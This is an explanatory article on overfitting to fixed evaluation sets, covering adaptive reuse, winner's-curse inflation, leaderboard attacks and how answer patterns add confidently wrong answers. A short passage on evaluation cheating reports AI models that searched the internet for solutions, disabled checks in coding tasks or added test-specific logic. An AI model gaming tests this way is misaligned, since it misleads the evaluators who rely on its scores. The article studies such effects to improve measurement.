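# Overfitting to a frozen holdout set: how case-by-case patterns raise accuracy and add confidently wrong answers

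## Fixed evaluation sets and the three possible results of a question

An evaluation set, also called a test set or holdout set, is a collection of questions with reference answers that developers hold back while they build a system, so that they can estimate how it will do on new questions. Developers often check a system against the same set many times and choose each change based on the latest results, a practice called adaptive reuse. The score on the set can then rise faster than performance on new questions. Any gain from adaptive reuse that does not carry over to new questions is overfitting to the holdout.

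Developers of question-answering systems often work case by case, reading the questions that the system failed and writing a rule for each. An answer pattern gives an answer whenever a question matches its trigger, and a refusal pattern withholds one. Each rule fixes the case that prompted it, which raises the score. But an answer pattern's trigger can also match new questions for which its answer is wrong, including some that the system would otherwise have declined. The system then gives a confidently wrong answer, which it presents as reliable without a warning.

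### The holdout method

The usual safeguard is the holdout method, which splits the data into separate sets. Developers train the system on the training set, using any technique they like. They use a validation set to compare versions and to pick the settings that the learning algorithm does not learn. They keep the test set for measuring the final version. For a two-part split, *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) gives two thirds for training and one third for testing as typical, and up to 90/10 for a large dataset.

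Fixed evaluation sets go back to 1959, when Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs scanned 1,800 handwritten characters from 50 writers. Woody Bledsoe, at Sandia Labs, trained a recogniser on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10, with an error of about 60%. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, think this may have been the first train-test split. Chao Kong Chow then tested on the same ten writers and got the error down to 41.7%. Richard Duda and Peter Hart, who also worked on Highleyman's characters, warned about repeated testing on the same data in their 1973 textbook. They called it "training on the testing data" and wrote that it "often escapes attention until new test samples are obtained".

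If a system would correctly answer a fraction p of all questions of some kind, and n of those questions are drawn at random after the system is fixed, then each has probability p of being one the system gets right, and the expected score is p. This is the reason for trusting a test score. The argument fails if the developer sees the n questions before choosing the system, because the system then depends on the questions, even though they were drawn at random. In the extreme case, the developer picks a lookup table of the n answers, which scores 100% on the set and zero on everything else.

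In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues likewise say that the estimate is valid because the predictor is independent of the holdout data. Most of what developers do falls between leaving the system untouched and building a lookup table. Dwork and colleagues list tuning settings, deciding when to stop training and the analyst's own decisions. Each makes the system depend slightly on the set, and picking the highest-scoring of many versions raises the score further. Developers use a validation set to make such choices, which is why they need a separate test set. If they change the system after seeing the test score, the test set becomes a second validation set.

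### Frozen, hidden and independent

Frozen, hidden and independent are different properties of an evaluation set, though people praise them as if they were much the same. A set is frozen if its questions stay the same, which makes scores from different months comparable but also makes adaptive reuse possible. It is hidden if developers cannot see it. It is independent of a particular system if its questions have not influenced that system through any channel. Independence therefore depends on the system as well as the set. The same hundred questions can be independent of one company's system, which has never run on them, even if they have heavily influenced another's.

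Hiding an evaluation set does not guarantee its independence, because scores reveal information about the answers. Suppose a secret test has 100 yes-or-no questions and competitors see only how many they got right. A competitor can submit a list of guesses, then flip one answer and submit again. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. By repeating this for each question, the competitor can work out every answer in 101 submissions without reading any of the questions.

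Few people deliberately fit a model to a holdout set, but ordinary development does so slowly and partially. According to a post on a Google blog, a team creates a dependency as soon as it changes its model because of a holdout score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes competitions in which entrants saw only their scores, never the test labels. Users of Kaggle, a competition platform, still reported many cases in which public scores turned out to be inflated when the final scores came in. ARC Prize, a contest built on abstract puzzles, had by 2024 reported roughly 10,000 scores on one private set of 100 tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). Its organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting, which is not the same as a measured effect.

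Kaggle's remedy is to divide the secret data in two, compute the running leaderboard from one portion, and score the other only at the end. Netflix had done the same with about three million secret film ratings in its prize competition of 2006 to 2009. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) points out that such a split in effect turns one secret set into a validation set and a test set. Both portions are frozen and hidden, but only the portion with no reported scores stays independent. That portion is a hidden exam because its questions come from the same source but have had no influence on the system being tested.

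An evaluation set can also be independent without anyone deliberately protecting it. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, originally had a test set as large as its 60,000-image training set, but only 10,000 of the test images became standard. The other 50,000 went unused, and when researchers later identified these "lost digits", almost no published system had been trained or tested on them.

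There is some evidence that keeping a benchmark private does little by itself to prevent overfitting. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks for saturation, which occurs when the leading models score too close together to tell apart. Private benchmarks had saturated about as much as public ones. However, only four of the 60 were private, and models can saturate a benchmark by mastering the task, so the finding is only weak evidence about overfitting.

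### Correct, wrong and refused

A system that may decline a question can produce three results: correct, wrong or refused. A score that records only whether the answer was right merges the last two. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a test of short factual questions in which a grader compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a page on a revised version of the test, explains that the third grade is there because declining to answer, when a model cannot come up with the answer, is better than giving a false one. A response counts as refused whatever the cause, such as low confidence, missing information or a refusal pattern.

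Here are two invented systems on the same 100 questions.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong | 10 | 30 |
| Refused | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 70/100 = 70% | 70/100 = 70% |
| Coverage | 80/100 = 80% | 100/100 = 100% |
| Error rate among answers | 10/80 = 12.5% | 30/100 = 30% |

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, so a refusal lowers it as much as a wrong answer does. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. The error rate among answers is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions answered, and it is the rate that matters to a user deciding whether to believe an answer. Accuracy equals coverage times one minus the error rate among answers, which for System A is 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.70. System B has the same accuracy as System A but gives three times as many wrong answers. Whether to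 deduct marks for wrong answers is a separate decision about scoring.

Research on selective prediction, the study of systems that may abstain, uses the same quantities under other names. In *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026), a predictor f is paired with a selection function s, which is 1 when the system answers and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is the probability that s(X) = 1, and risk, usually called selective risk in the literature, is the average loss over the cases where s(X) = 1. If a wrong answer has loss 1 and a correct answer loss 0, selective risk is the error rate among answers. The classic policy is Chow's rule, named after the same Chow who reused Bledsoe's split. Under this rule, the system answers only when the probability of its most likely answer reaches a set threshold.

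Selective risk is easy to abuse when it is the only measure. A system that answers one question in a thousand and gets it right has an error rate of zero, and the error rate of a system that refuses everything is undefined because it has answered no questions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) therefore aims to minimise selective risk at a controlled level of coverage in scientific question answering, instead of maximising plain accuracy.

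### How far luck can move a score

Even an independent set gives only an estimate, because another draw of questions would have produced another score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a set as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy on that whole population. For an accuracy p on n questions it is

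$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 70% accuracy on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. On 1,000 questions it is 1.4 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it puts the true accuracy between about 61% and 79% with 100 questions, and between about 67% and 73% with 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The error rate among answers is calculated only from the questions a system answered. System A answered 80, so its 12.5% error rate has a standard error of about 3.7 points.

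These figures are too small when questions come in related groups. MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, repeats each problem in several languages, and Miller found that accounting for the repetition raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, where many questions share one passage of text, the correction tripled the standard error. An in-house set with ten rewordings of every question would have the same problem. The formula is also unreliable on small sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the central limit theorem, which the usual intervals rely on, for fewer than a few hundred questions, so the 100-question example is doubtful. When a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about its accuracy.

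A more serious limit is that the arithmetic does not account for adaptive reuse. Suppose a developer reads five failed questions out of 100, writes five answer patterns and runs the set again. Five more answers are correct and nothing else changes. Miller recommends comparing two systems question by question, which is normally good advice because it cancels out differences in difficulty. Here the difference is 1 on five questions and 0 on the other 95, so the gain is 5 points with a standard error of about 2.2, which is statistically significant by the conventional test. It would be just as significant if the patterns were useless on every other question. The calculation is valid only for a change chosen without looking at the test questions, and the developer wrote these patterns specifically for the five that the system had failed.

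### Training-set overfitting, contamination and cheating

In ordinary overfitting, a system learns accidental patterns in its training examples along with the real ones, and does worse on other examples. A test set reveals this as a gap between, say, 99% accuracy in training and 70% in testing. Overfitting to the holdout set may not leave such a gap, because it inflates the test score itself. Developers need new questions from the same source to detect it.

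*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) defines contamination as the presence in training data of test questions, or of paraphrases, translations or discussions of them. It often happens by accident, when a web scrape picks up a benchmark's files or a blog post with worked solutions. It can raise scores substantially. In an experiment from *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained the same small model separately on different datasets. With 15,000 clean examples, it averaged 42.5% over six benchmarks. With 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the benchmarks, under 14,000 examples in all, it averaged 53.3%. With 1.2 million clean examples, it averaged 61.2%. Compared with the 15,000-example result, including the benchmarks produced more than half the gain that came from using eighty times as much clean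 data.

Contamination means that test questions have entered the model's weights through its training data, whereas a developer can overfit to the holdout using only its scores. A developer who fixes failures case by case comes close to contamination, having read the failed questions. But the resulting patterns go into the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model whose weights stay fixed, so a search of the training data would find nothing. Some sources use the terms less strictly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes how researchers' gradual selection of methods that suit a popular benchmark leads to overfitting, "effectively contaminating the benchmark". The distinction is still useful because removing test questions from the training data does not correct for test scores having guided development.

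Cheating takes place during the test. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman count a model as cheating when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how evaluators have implemented it. Their examples include models that searched the internet for solutions and models that disabled the checks in a coding task. By this definition, a shortcut the evaluator didn't intend can be cheating even if no written rule forbids it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines cheating in a way that is closer to rule-breaking, as an action that reaches the goal by an unintended route and is either outside the task's scope or explicitly disallowed by the rules.

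Developers can overfit to the holdout between runs, in good faith and without breaking any rules. The closest parallel on Hamin and Edelman's list is models that added test-specific logic to their code. A developer who writes an answer pattern for a failed question may produce nearly the same code, with nearly the same effect on the score.

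## How repeated tuning inflates the score on a fixed set

### Picking the best of several variants

Luck alone can raise a score, even if the developer never reads the failed questions. Suppose a developer writes twenty variants of a system, such as twenty wordings of one prompt, each with a true accuracy of exactly 70%. The developer runs them all on a frozen set of 100 questions and keeps the highest scorer. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 points, so some variants will score around 65% and others around 75% by chance. If their errors are independent, the winner will score about 78.6% on average, which is 8.6 points above its true accuracy.

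*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the rule behind this figure. When all candidates are equally good, the winner's average overestimate is the standard error times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, where N is the number of candidates. For twenty candidates, that maximum is 1.87, so a standard error of 4.58 points produces an average overestimate of 8.6 points. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which everyone bids on a prize of the same unknown value and the highest bidder has usually overestimated it. A bidder with a perfect estimate would beat nine rivals only if all nine guessed too low, which happens in about one auction in 500.

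The table gives the average inflation for equally good variants with independent errors and a true accuracy of 70%.

| Variants tried | Inflation on 100 questions | Inflation on 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 7.1 points | 2.2 points |
| 20 | 8.6 points | 2.7 points |
| 50 | 10.3 points | 3.3 points |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few variants. On 100 questions, the first ten add 7.1 points and the next forty add only 3.2. These figures approximate the scores as normally distributed, but *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) proves an upper limit on the inflation that holds for independent errors with any distribution. For the twenty variants on 100 questions, that limit is 14.1 points.

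The winning variant is no worse than the others, and it will still answer 70% of new questions correctly. The harm comes from acting on the inflated score, for instance by replacing an older system whose true accuracy is 75%.

Real variants differ in quality, and *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows that such differences can only reduce the inflation, because a truly better variant needs less luck to win. If the true accuracies of the twenty variants vary as much as the noise does, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the formula in *Decision System Engineering* gives an inflation of about 6 points instead of 8.6. In that case the winner is also truly better than the average variant by about 6 points, so its score makes the improvement look twice as large as it is.

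### Variants that make the same mistakes

Twenty wordings of one prompt will mostly fail on the same questions, so their errors are not independent. If the frozen set happens to contain easy questions, all twenty scores go up together. Among equally good variants, one can win only through luck that the others don't share. If their scores all have the same pairwise correlation ρ, the inflation is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the scores were independent.

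With ρ = 0.5, the 8.6 points shrink to 6.1, and with ρ = 0.9 they shrink to 2.7. A correlation as high as 0.9 means that two variants that are each right 70% of the time differ on only about 4 questions in 100, compared with 42 if their errors were independent.

It is easy to use the wrong correlation between versions' scores when estimating the inflation. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined five fine-tuned versions of one small language model on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319. The correlation was about 0.90 when all the questions were pooled. Leaderboards often rank models by the plain average of their benchmark scores, though, and the correlation of that average was only 0.46. GSM8K counts for half of the average and has much noisier scores, so it supplied 91% of the variance, and the versions'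 scores were far less correlated on it. A developer who used 0.90 instead of 0.46 would underestimate the inflation by more than half. The correlation also depends on what is treated as random. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the correlation of the average rose to 0.92.

Meta tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on a public comparison platform before one release and published the best, so Yang and Chen use 27 variants as a reference case. Depending on how correlated the variants are, 27 of them require the same statistical correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones.

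Viakhirev and colleagues measured this inflation by running one language model in eight configurations, with or without worked examples in the prompt, with or without step-by-step reasoning, and at two levels of randomness. They treated each configuration's score on 4,000 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro as its true accuracy. Then they repeatedly drew 64 questions, scored all eight configurations on them and picked the one with the highest score. The winner's score on the 64 questions averaged 3.09 points above the true accuracy of the best configuration, while the winner's own true accuracy averaged 0.44 points below it. On three other benchmarks, the same procedure inflated the score by 1.1 to 1.8 points.

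Splitting the budget instead, so that each configuration got its own eight questions, raised the inflation on MMLU-Pro to 18.87 points. Scoring every configuration on the same questions therefore works much better, because each one is tested on more questions and the luck they share in the draw of questions cancels out when they are compared.

### Choosing each change by the last score

So far, the developer has written all the variants before seeing any scores. Yang and Chen exclude variants that developers generate in response to benchmark feedback from their guarantee, and with good reason, since the mathematics changes. Let k be the number of variants that a developer scores and n the number of questions in the set. The worst-case inflation grows in proportion to

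$$\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}} \;\text{ for variants fixed in advance,} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} \;\text{ for variants chosen adaptively.}$$

These expressions are orders of magnitude with the constants left out, and they describe how the risk grows with the number of variants. Going from 100 variants to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by 1.4 and the second by 10. Because the constants are missing, √(20/100) ≈ 0.45 does not predict an inflation of 45 points for twenty variants on 100 questions.

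The logarithm comes from adding up the variants' error probabilities. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that one fixed variant's score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). With k fixed variants, the probability that at least one score is that far off is at most k times this bound. Because ε² is in the exponent, a slightly larger ε offsets a much larger k.

A developer who uses each score to decide which changes to keep is in effect choosing among far more variants than they run. Suppose a developer tries ten useless changes. Each change alters the answers to four questions out of 100, a different four each time, and each altered answer is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The developer keeps a change if the score rises and drops it otherwise. A change gains two points with probability 4/16 and four points with probability 1/16, so each one adds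 0.75 points on average. After ten changes, the score has risen by 7.5 points on average, but accuracy on new questions has not changed.

If the developer had picked only the best of the ten changes, the gain would have been about 2.9 points. The difference arises because ten keep-or-drop decisions can lead to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different systems, and the developer has in effect found the highest scorer among them in about ten runs. In general, k such decisions select from 2ᵏ systems. Replacing k with 2ᵏ in the first expression turns log k into a multiple of k, which gives the second expression.

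Dwork and colleagues describe the same growth in terms of analyses that the developer would have run if the data had come out differently. They call this the "garden of forking paths", a name borrowed from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken. If the developer fixes all the tests in advance, the number of questions needed for a given precision grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. If each test may depend on earlier results and the developer sees the plain score every time, the number of questions needed grows in direct proportion to the number of tests.

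### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* describes an attack that reaches the √(k/n) rate without knowledge of the task. Suppose a contest has 10,000 hidden yes-or-no answers and reports the score of every submission.

1. The attacker writes 400 lists of random answers and submits each one.
2. The scores scatter around 50% with a standard error of half a point. The attacker keeps the lists that scored above 50%, which will be about 200 of them, with an average score of about 50.4%.
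3. For each question, the attacker takes the answer that most of the kept lists give, and submits the result.

A kept list has the right answer to any one question with probability 0.504 instead of 0.5. This advantage barely helps a single list, but a majority vote combines the small advantages of many lists. Of 200 votes on a question, an average of 100.8 are right, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. The majority is therefore right slightly more often than not, and the combined list scores about 54.5%.

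The attacker can also use the rejected lists. A list that scored 49.6% would score 50.4% with every answer reversed, so the attacker can reverse each list that scored below 50% and take a majority vote across all 400. This raises the score to about 56%. The best single list would have scored only about 51.5%, so about three quarters of the inflation comes from combining the lists. On fresh questions, the same procedure scores 50%, because random answers are unrelated to the correct ones.

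For this version of the attack, the missing constant is about 1/π when k is much smaller than n. The inflation is then about √(k/n)/π, which here is 0.2/3.14, or 6.4 percentage points. Four times as many submissions would roughly double the inflation and raise the score to about 62.5%.

*The Ladder* reports a simulation with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The attack steadily improved that score without the attacker knowing which labels determined it, but the final submission did no better than chance on the other 8,000. Rounding the scores gives little protection because the theorem still holds when every reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

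The attacker can write all 400 random lists in advance, so the attack is adaptive only in its final vote, which depends on the lists' scores. An honest developer does something similar by testing many small changes separately, keeping those that raised the score and shipping them together.

### More possible answers

When each question has two possible answers, a list of answers that scores well by luck gives some information about every question. It gives less as the number of possible answers grows. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) studied tasks with m answer classes, all equally likely as far as the attacker knows. They proved that, up to logarithmic factors, k submissions on n questions can inflate the score by at most order √(k/(mn)) while k is smaller than about n/m. The number of submissions an attacker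 needs to reach a given inflation therefore grows at least in proportion to m. In their simulations with 100,000 questions, it grew somewhat faster.

Feldman and colleagues also attacked ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes. They started from a model with 75.1% accuracy and allowed about 5,200 submissions. Using the model's own probabilities to guide the guesses raised accuracy by 0.42 points. Attacking only the 10,000 images on which the model was least confident increased the gain to 1.44 points. The largest gain, 3.0 points, came from also restricting each guess to the model's two most likely classes, which makes the problem nearly binary. Three points is a small gain for a deliberate attack of that size, and they suggest that having many classes is one reason popular benchmarks have shown little overfitting.

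This protection is weaker for a developer who works case by case. In these results, the attacker sees only the overall score. Feldman and colleagues note that their proof also covers other kinds of feedback, with a limit that depends on how many bits the attacker receives. A total score on 100 questions can take 101 values, which is less than 7 bits. A list showing which questions the system got right can carry 100 bits, and a developer who reads the reference answers learns still more. Such a developer could write an answer pattern for every failed question and score 100% after one round, however many possible answers each question has. The number of runs is therefore a poor measure of how much a developer has learned from a set.

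### Variable selection on data with no signal

A routine analysis can overfit to a holdout even without an attacker, as in a statistical example called Freedman's paradox. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) gives a version in which an analyst wants to explain blood pressure from hundreds of measurements of people's diets. The analyst first picks the foods that correlate with blood pressure, then fits a model to those foods on the same data and runs a standard significance test. The test doesn't correct for the earlier selection, so it can indicate a strong relationship where none exists.

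Dwork, Feldman and colleagues built an experiment on this idea in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), but gave their simulated analyst a proper holdout set. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random variables and a label chosen by a coin flip. The variables could not predict the label, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst put half of the records in a training set and half in a holdout set, then built a classifier as follows.

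The analyst ranked the variables by how strongly they correlated with the label in the training set and took the top ones, up to 500. The analyst then did something that looks like good practice, computing the same correlations on the holdout set and keeping a variable only if its correlation had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a threshold in both. The classifier combined the remaining variables using only the sign of each correlation, and the analyst measured its accuracy on both sets.

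With 500 variables selected in the first step, the classifier averaged over 63% accuracy on both sets across 100 runs, with a standard deviation below half a point. On fresh data, it was right half the time. By the usual calculation, 63% accuracy on 10,000 records is 26 standard errors above chance, so an ordinary significance test would have strongly indicated that the classifier worked.

The analyst had used both the training and holdout sets to choose the variables, and the scores on the two sets were too close to reveal the overfitting. The mechanism is close to that of the majority-vote attack. Each chosen variable has a small accidental correlation with the holdout labels, and the classifier adds these correlations up.

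Dwork and colleagues designed the experiment to demonstrate Thresholdout, an algorithm that limits what a holdout reveals. They used data without any signal, which is the most favourable case for such a demonstration. In a task with real structure, many variables would pass the check because they are useful. The experiment shows that a sensible-looking procedure can produce 13 points of false accuracy, but not that developers usually get anywhere near that much.

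### Two prompts that tied on 24 examples

On a very small set, noise can mislead a developer even without much reuse. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) studied a panel of three AI agents that judge whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. All three ran on the same model, but their instructions made one a sceptic, one an advocate for the claim and one a domain expert. An automatic procedure examined the panel's failures on a development set of 24 examples and rewrote the instructions. Ji then tested the rewritten instructions on 120 held-out examples.

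| Instructions | 24 development examples | 120 held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5% | 53.33% |
| Rewritten, starting with the sceptic | 66.7% | 59.17% |
| Rewritten, starting with the domain expert | 66.7% | 50.83% |

Both rewrites got 16 of the 24 development examples right, one more than the original instructions, so a developer relying on those examples would have had no reason to prefer one rewrite over the other. On the held-out set they differed by 8.34 points, and the one that started with the domain expert did worse than the original.

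With 24 examples, each answer is worth 4.2 points, and a score of 16 has a standard error of about 9.6 points. A true difference of 8.34 points would amount to two answers. On the held-out set, the better rewrite got every question right that the other did, plus ten more. Even if it had the same one-sided advantage on all questions of this kind, the two would still tie on about one in eight sets of 24.

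Ji describes the case as overfitting that a small development set had hidden, but much of the fall in all three scores probably comes from the development examples being easier. Nobody had tuned the original instructions on the 24 development examples, yet they also scored 9 points lower on the held-out set. Only the domain-expert rewrite fell by clearly more, about 16 points.

The 8.34-point gap is uncertain. Ji tested seven rewrites, and these two had the highest and lowest held-out scores, so selection has probably widened the difference. Repeated runs of the original instructions varied by about 3.3 points. The sceptic rewrite's advantage over the original had a p-value of 0.016, which rises to about 0.11 after correcting for the seven comparisons. But the sceptic rewrite also gained 5 points on a second set of 120 examples, which is some evidence that the improvement is real.

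The sceptic rewrite gained seven correct answers over the original instructions on the first held-out set and lost none. The original panel had abstained in all seven cases. Ji's accuracy measure counts abstentions as errors, so an abstention that became a wrong answer would not have changed the score.

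## How an added pattern moves answers between correct, wrong and refused

Accuracy counts a refusal the same as a wrong answer, so to see the full effect of a new rule, a developer has to compare each question's result before and after adding it.

### Trigger, action and reach

A pattern has a trigger, the condition a question must meet, and an action, what the system does when a question meets it. Suppose a library's enquiry system declines to answer "What time does the Northgate branch close on Sunday?" The developer adds a pattern whose trigger is that the question contains both "close" and "Sunday", and whose action is to answer "4 pm". A refusal pattern could use the same trigger but send the reader to the front desk.

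A pattern's reach is the share of new questions that match its trigger. If 12 of the next 1,000 questions contain both words, the library rule has a reach of 1.2%. Some of those 12 may be about Northgate and others about branches that close at noon, so reach doesn't measure how often the answer is right. A developer can measure reach without reference answers by running the trigger over a log of new questions, but checking how often the action is right requires someone who knows the answers.

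A pattern triggered only by the full text of one frozen question is an entry in a lookup table. It adds a point to the score on 100 questions but has almost no effect on users, because users rarely type that exact text. A pattern that matches more questions has more chances to help and to do harm.

A rule in the prompt can affect every answer, because the model reads it with each question. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added some generic rules to the prompts of Qwen 2.5, a small language model, and tested 30 cases on each of three tasks. The number of cases that passed every check rose from 4 to 22 for extracting data in a strict format. It fell from 26 to 9 for answering from supplied documents with citations, and from 20 to 17 for following assorted instructions. The total went from 50 to 48 out of 90, so an overall score would have hidden both large changes.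 Commey ran each case only once, and many of the cases came from templates, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain.

### The nine possible moves

The system can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly or refuse it, and a change can move the question from any of these outcomes to another or leave it where it was. The table shows what each combination of before and after means for a user.

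| Before the change | Correct afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Refused afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The user still gets a good answer | The user gets a false answer where the system used to be right | The user has to look elsewhere for an answer that the system had |
| Wrong | The user gets a good answer instead of a false one | The user still gets a false answer, perhaps a different one | The user is no longer misled and knows to look elsewhere |
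| Refused | The user gets an answer that was missing before | The user gets a false answer instead of a warning | The user still has to look elsewhere |

Accuracy changes only when an answer moves into or out of "correct", so moves between refused and wrong don't affect it.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a change from correct to wrong a negative flip, and defines the negative flip rate as the share of all questions that change this way. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the same name for the share of questions the old model got right that the new model gets wrong. If an old system got 600 of 1,000 questions right and the new one gets 10 of those 600 wrong, the rate is 1.0% by the 2020 definition and 1.7% by the 2026 one.

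*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends that developers report all four combinations of correct and wrong, before and after, instead of a single count of wrong answers. This is clearly better than a total, but the four-cell table has no place for refusals. If an evaluator counts refusals as wrong, a refusal that becomes a false answer appears in the table as an error that stayed an error.

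Nearly all of a system's new errors can come from questions it previously refused to answer. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) had models reason for longer about factual questions and graded the responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted. With more reasoning, the share of SimpleQA questions that gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answered wrongly rose by about 25 percentage points, without a consistent gain in accuracy. The model had declined to answer 95.0% of the questions it newly got wrong when it reasoned less. With more reasoning, the share of wrong answers from xAI's Grok-3 mini fell by 4.4 points, and the model declined to answer 93.1% of the questions it no longer got wrong.

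A score can also stay the same while many results change. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *After the Fix*, gave an AI agent 100 tasks in banking, law and consulting, each with a full record of an earlier task. In one condition the record stopped at a failed attempt, and in the other it continued until the agent had repaired the failure. The agent completed 45 tasks in each condition, but with the longer record it completed ten tasks it had failed with the shorter one and failed ten it had completed.

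### Thirty answer patterns: an invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. On a frozen set of 100 questions, a system gets 60 correct and 10 wrong, and refuses 30. The developer reads the 30 refused questions and writes an answer pattern for each. The system now gets 90 correct and 10 wrong, and refuses none.

A hidden exam also draws 1,000 questions from the same source. Before the change, the system gets 600 correct and 100 wrong, and refuses 300. These proportions are the same as on the frozen set, so the frozen set measured the system's performance accurately until the developer tuned against it.

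The thirty patterns match 200 exam questions, which is a combined reach of 20%:

- The system used to refuse 150 of them. It now answers 60 correctly and 90 wrongly.
- It used to answer 30 correctly. The patterns make 10 of these wrong and leave 20 correct.
- It used to answer 20 wrongly. The patterns correct 8 and leave 12 wrong.

Adding the 800 questions that match no pattern gives the full table of moves on the exam.

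| Before the patterns | Correct afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Refused afterwards | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 590 | 10 | 0 | 600 |
| Wrong | 8 | 92 | 0 | 100 |
| Refused | 60 | 90 | 150 | 300 |
| Total afterwards | 658 | 192 | 150 | 1,000 |

The usual measures follow from the totals.

| | Frozen set, before | Frozen set, after | Exam, before | Exam, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
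| Accuracy | 60% | 90% | 60.0% | 65.8% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 10% | 10% | 10.0% | 19.2% |
| Coverage | 70% | 100% | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Error rate among answers | 14.3% | 10.0% | 14.3% | 22.6% |

Accuracy rises by 30 points on the frozen set and by 5.8 on the exam, so 24.2 points of the gain are overfitting to the holdout and 5.8 are a real improvement. A developer who checked only accuracy, even on a hidden exam, would conclude that the patterns worked less well than hoped but were worth keeping. They would miss that the number of wrong answers nearly doubled, from 100 to 192.

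The developer would not have noticed the problem by tracking the error rate among answers on the frozen set either, because that rate falls from 14.3% to 10%. The patterns corrected none of the ten wrong answers, and the rate falls only because the system now gives 100 answers instead of 70. On the exam, the same patterns raise the rate to 22.6%.

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports wrong answers both as a share of all questions and as a share of the answers given. Both shares rise on this exam, but the first can rise without the second. If a system answers twice as many questions and the same share of its answers are wrong, it gives twice as many wrong answers.

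The old and new answers also differ greatly in accuracy, which the average doesn't show. Before the change, six out of seven answers were right. The system has since started to answer 150 more questions, and it gets only two in five of those right. Nothing in the output distinguishes the new answers from the old ones, so users who have learned to trust the system will probably trust both equally.

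Overall, the patterns add 58 correct answers and 92 wrong ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a correct one.

### Ten refusal patterns from the same start

Suppose the developer had instead read the ten wrong answers on the frozen set and written a refusal pattern for each. The system would then get 60 correct, get none wrong and refuse 40. Its accuracy would still be 60%, and its error rate among answers would fall from 14.3% to zero.

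On the exam, these ten patterns turn 25 wrong answers and 35 correct ones into refusals, which leaves 565 correct, 75 wrong and 360 refused. Accuracy falls to 56.5% and coverage to 64%, and three quarters of the wrong answers remain. The error rate among answered questions is 75/640, or 11.7%.

The patterns pick out wrong answers better than chance. Of the 60 answers they withhold, 42% were wrong, compared with 14.3% of all the system's answers. Withholding 60 answers at random would have removed about 9 wrong answers and 51 correct ones, leaving the error rate among the remaining answers unchanged on average. The ten patterns still withhold more correct answers than wrong ones, because the system started with six times as many correct answers.

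The refusal patterns lowered accuracy by 3.5 points but removed a quarter of the wrong answers. The answer patterns raised accuracy by 5.8 points but added 92 wrong answers.

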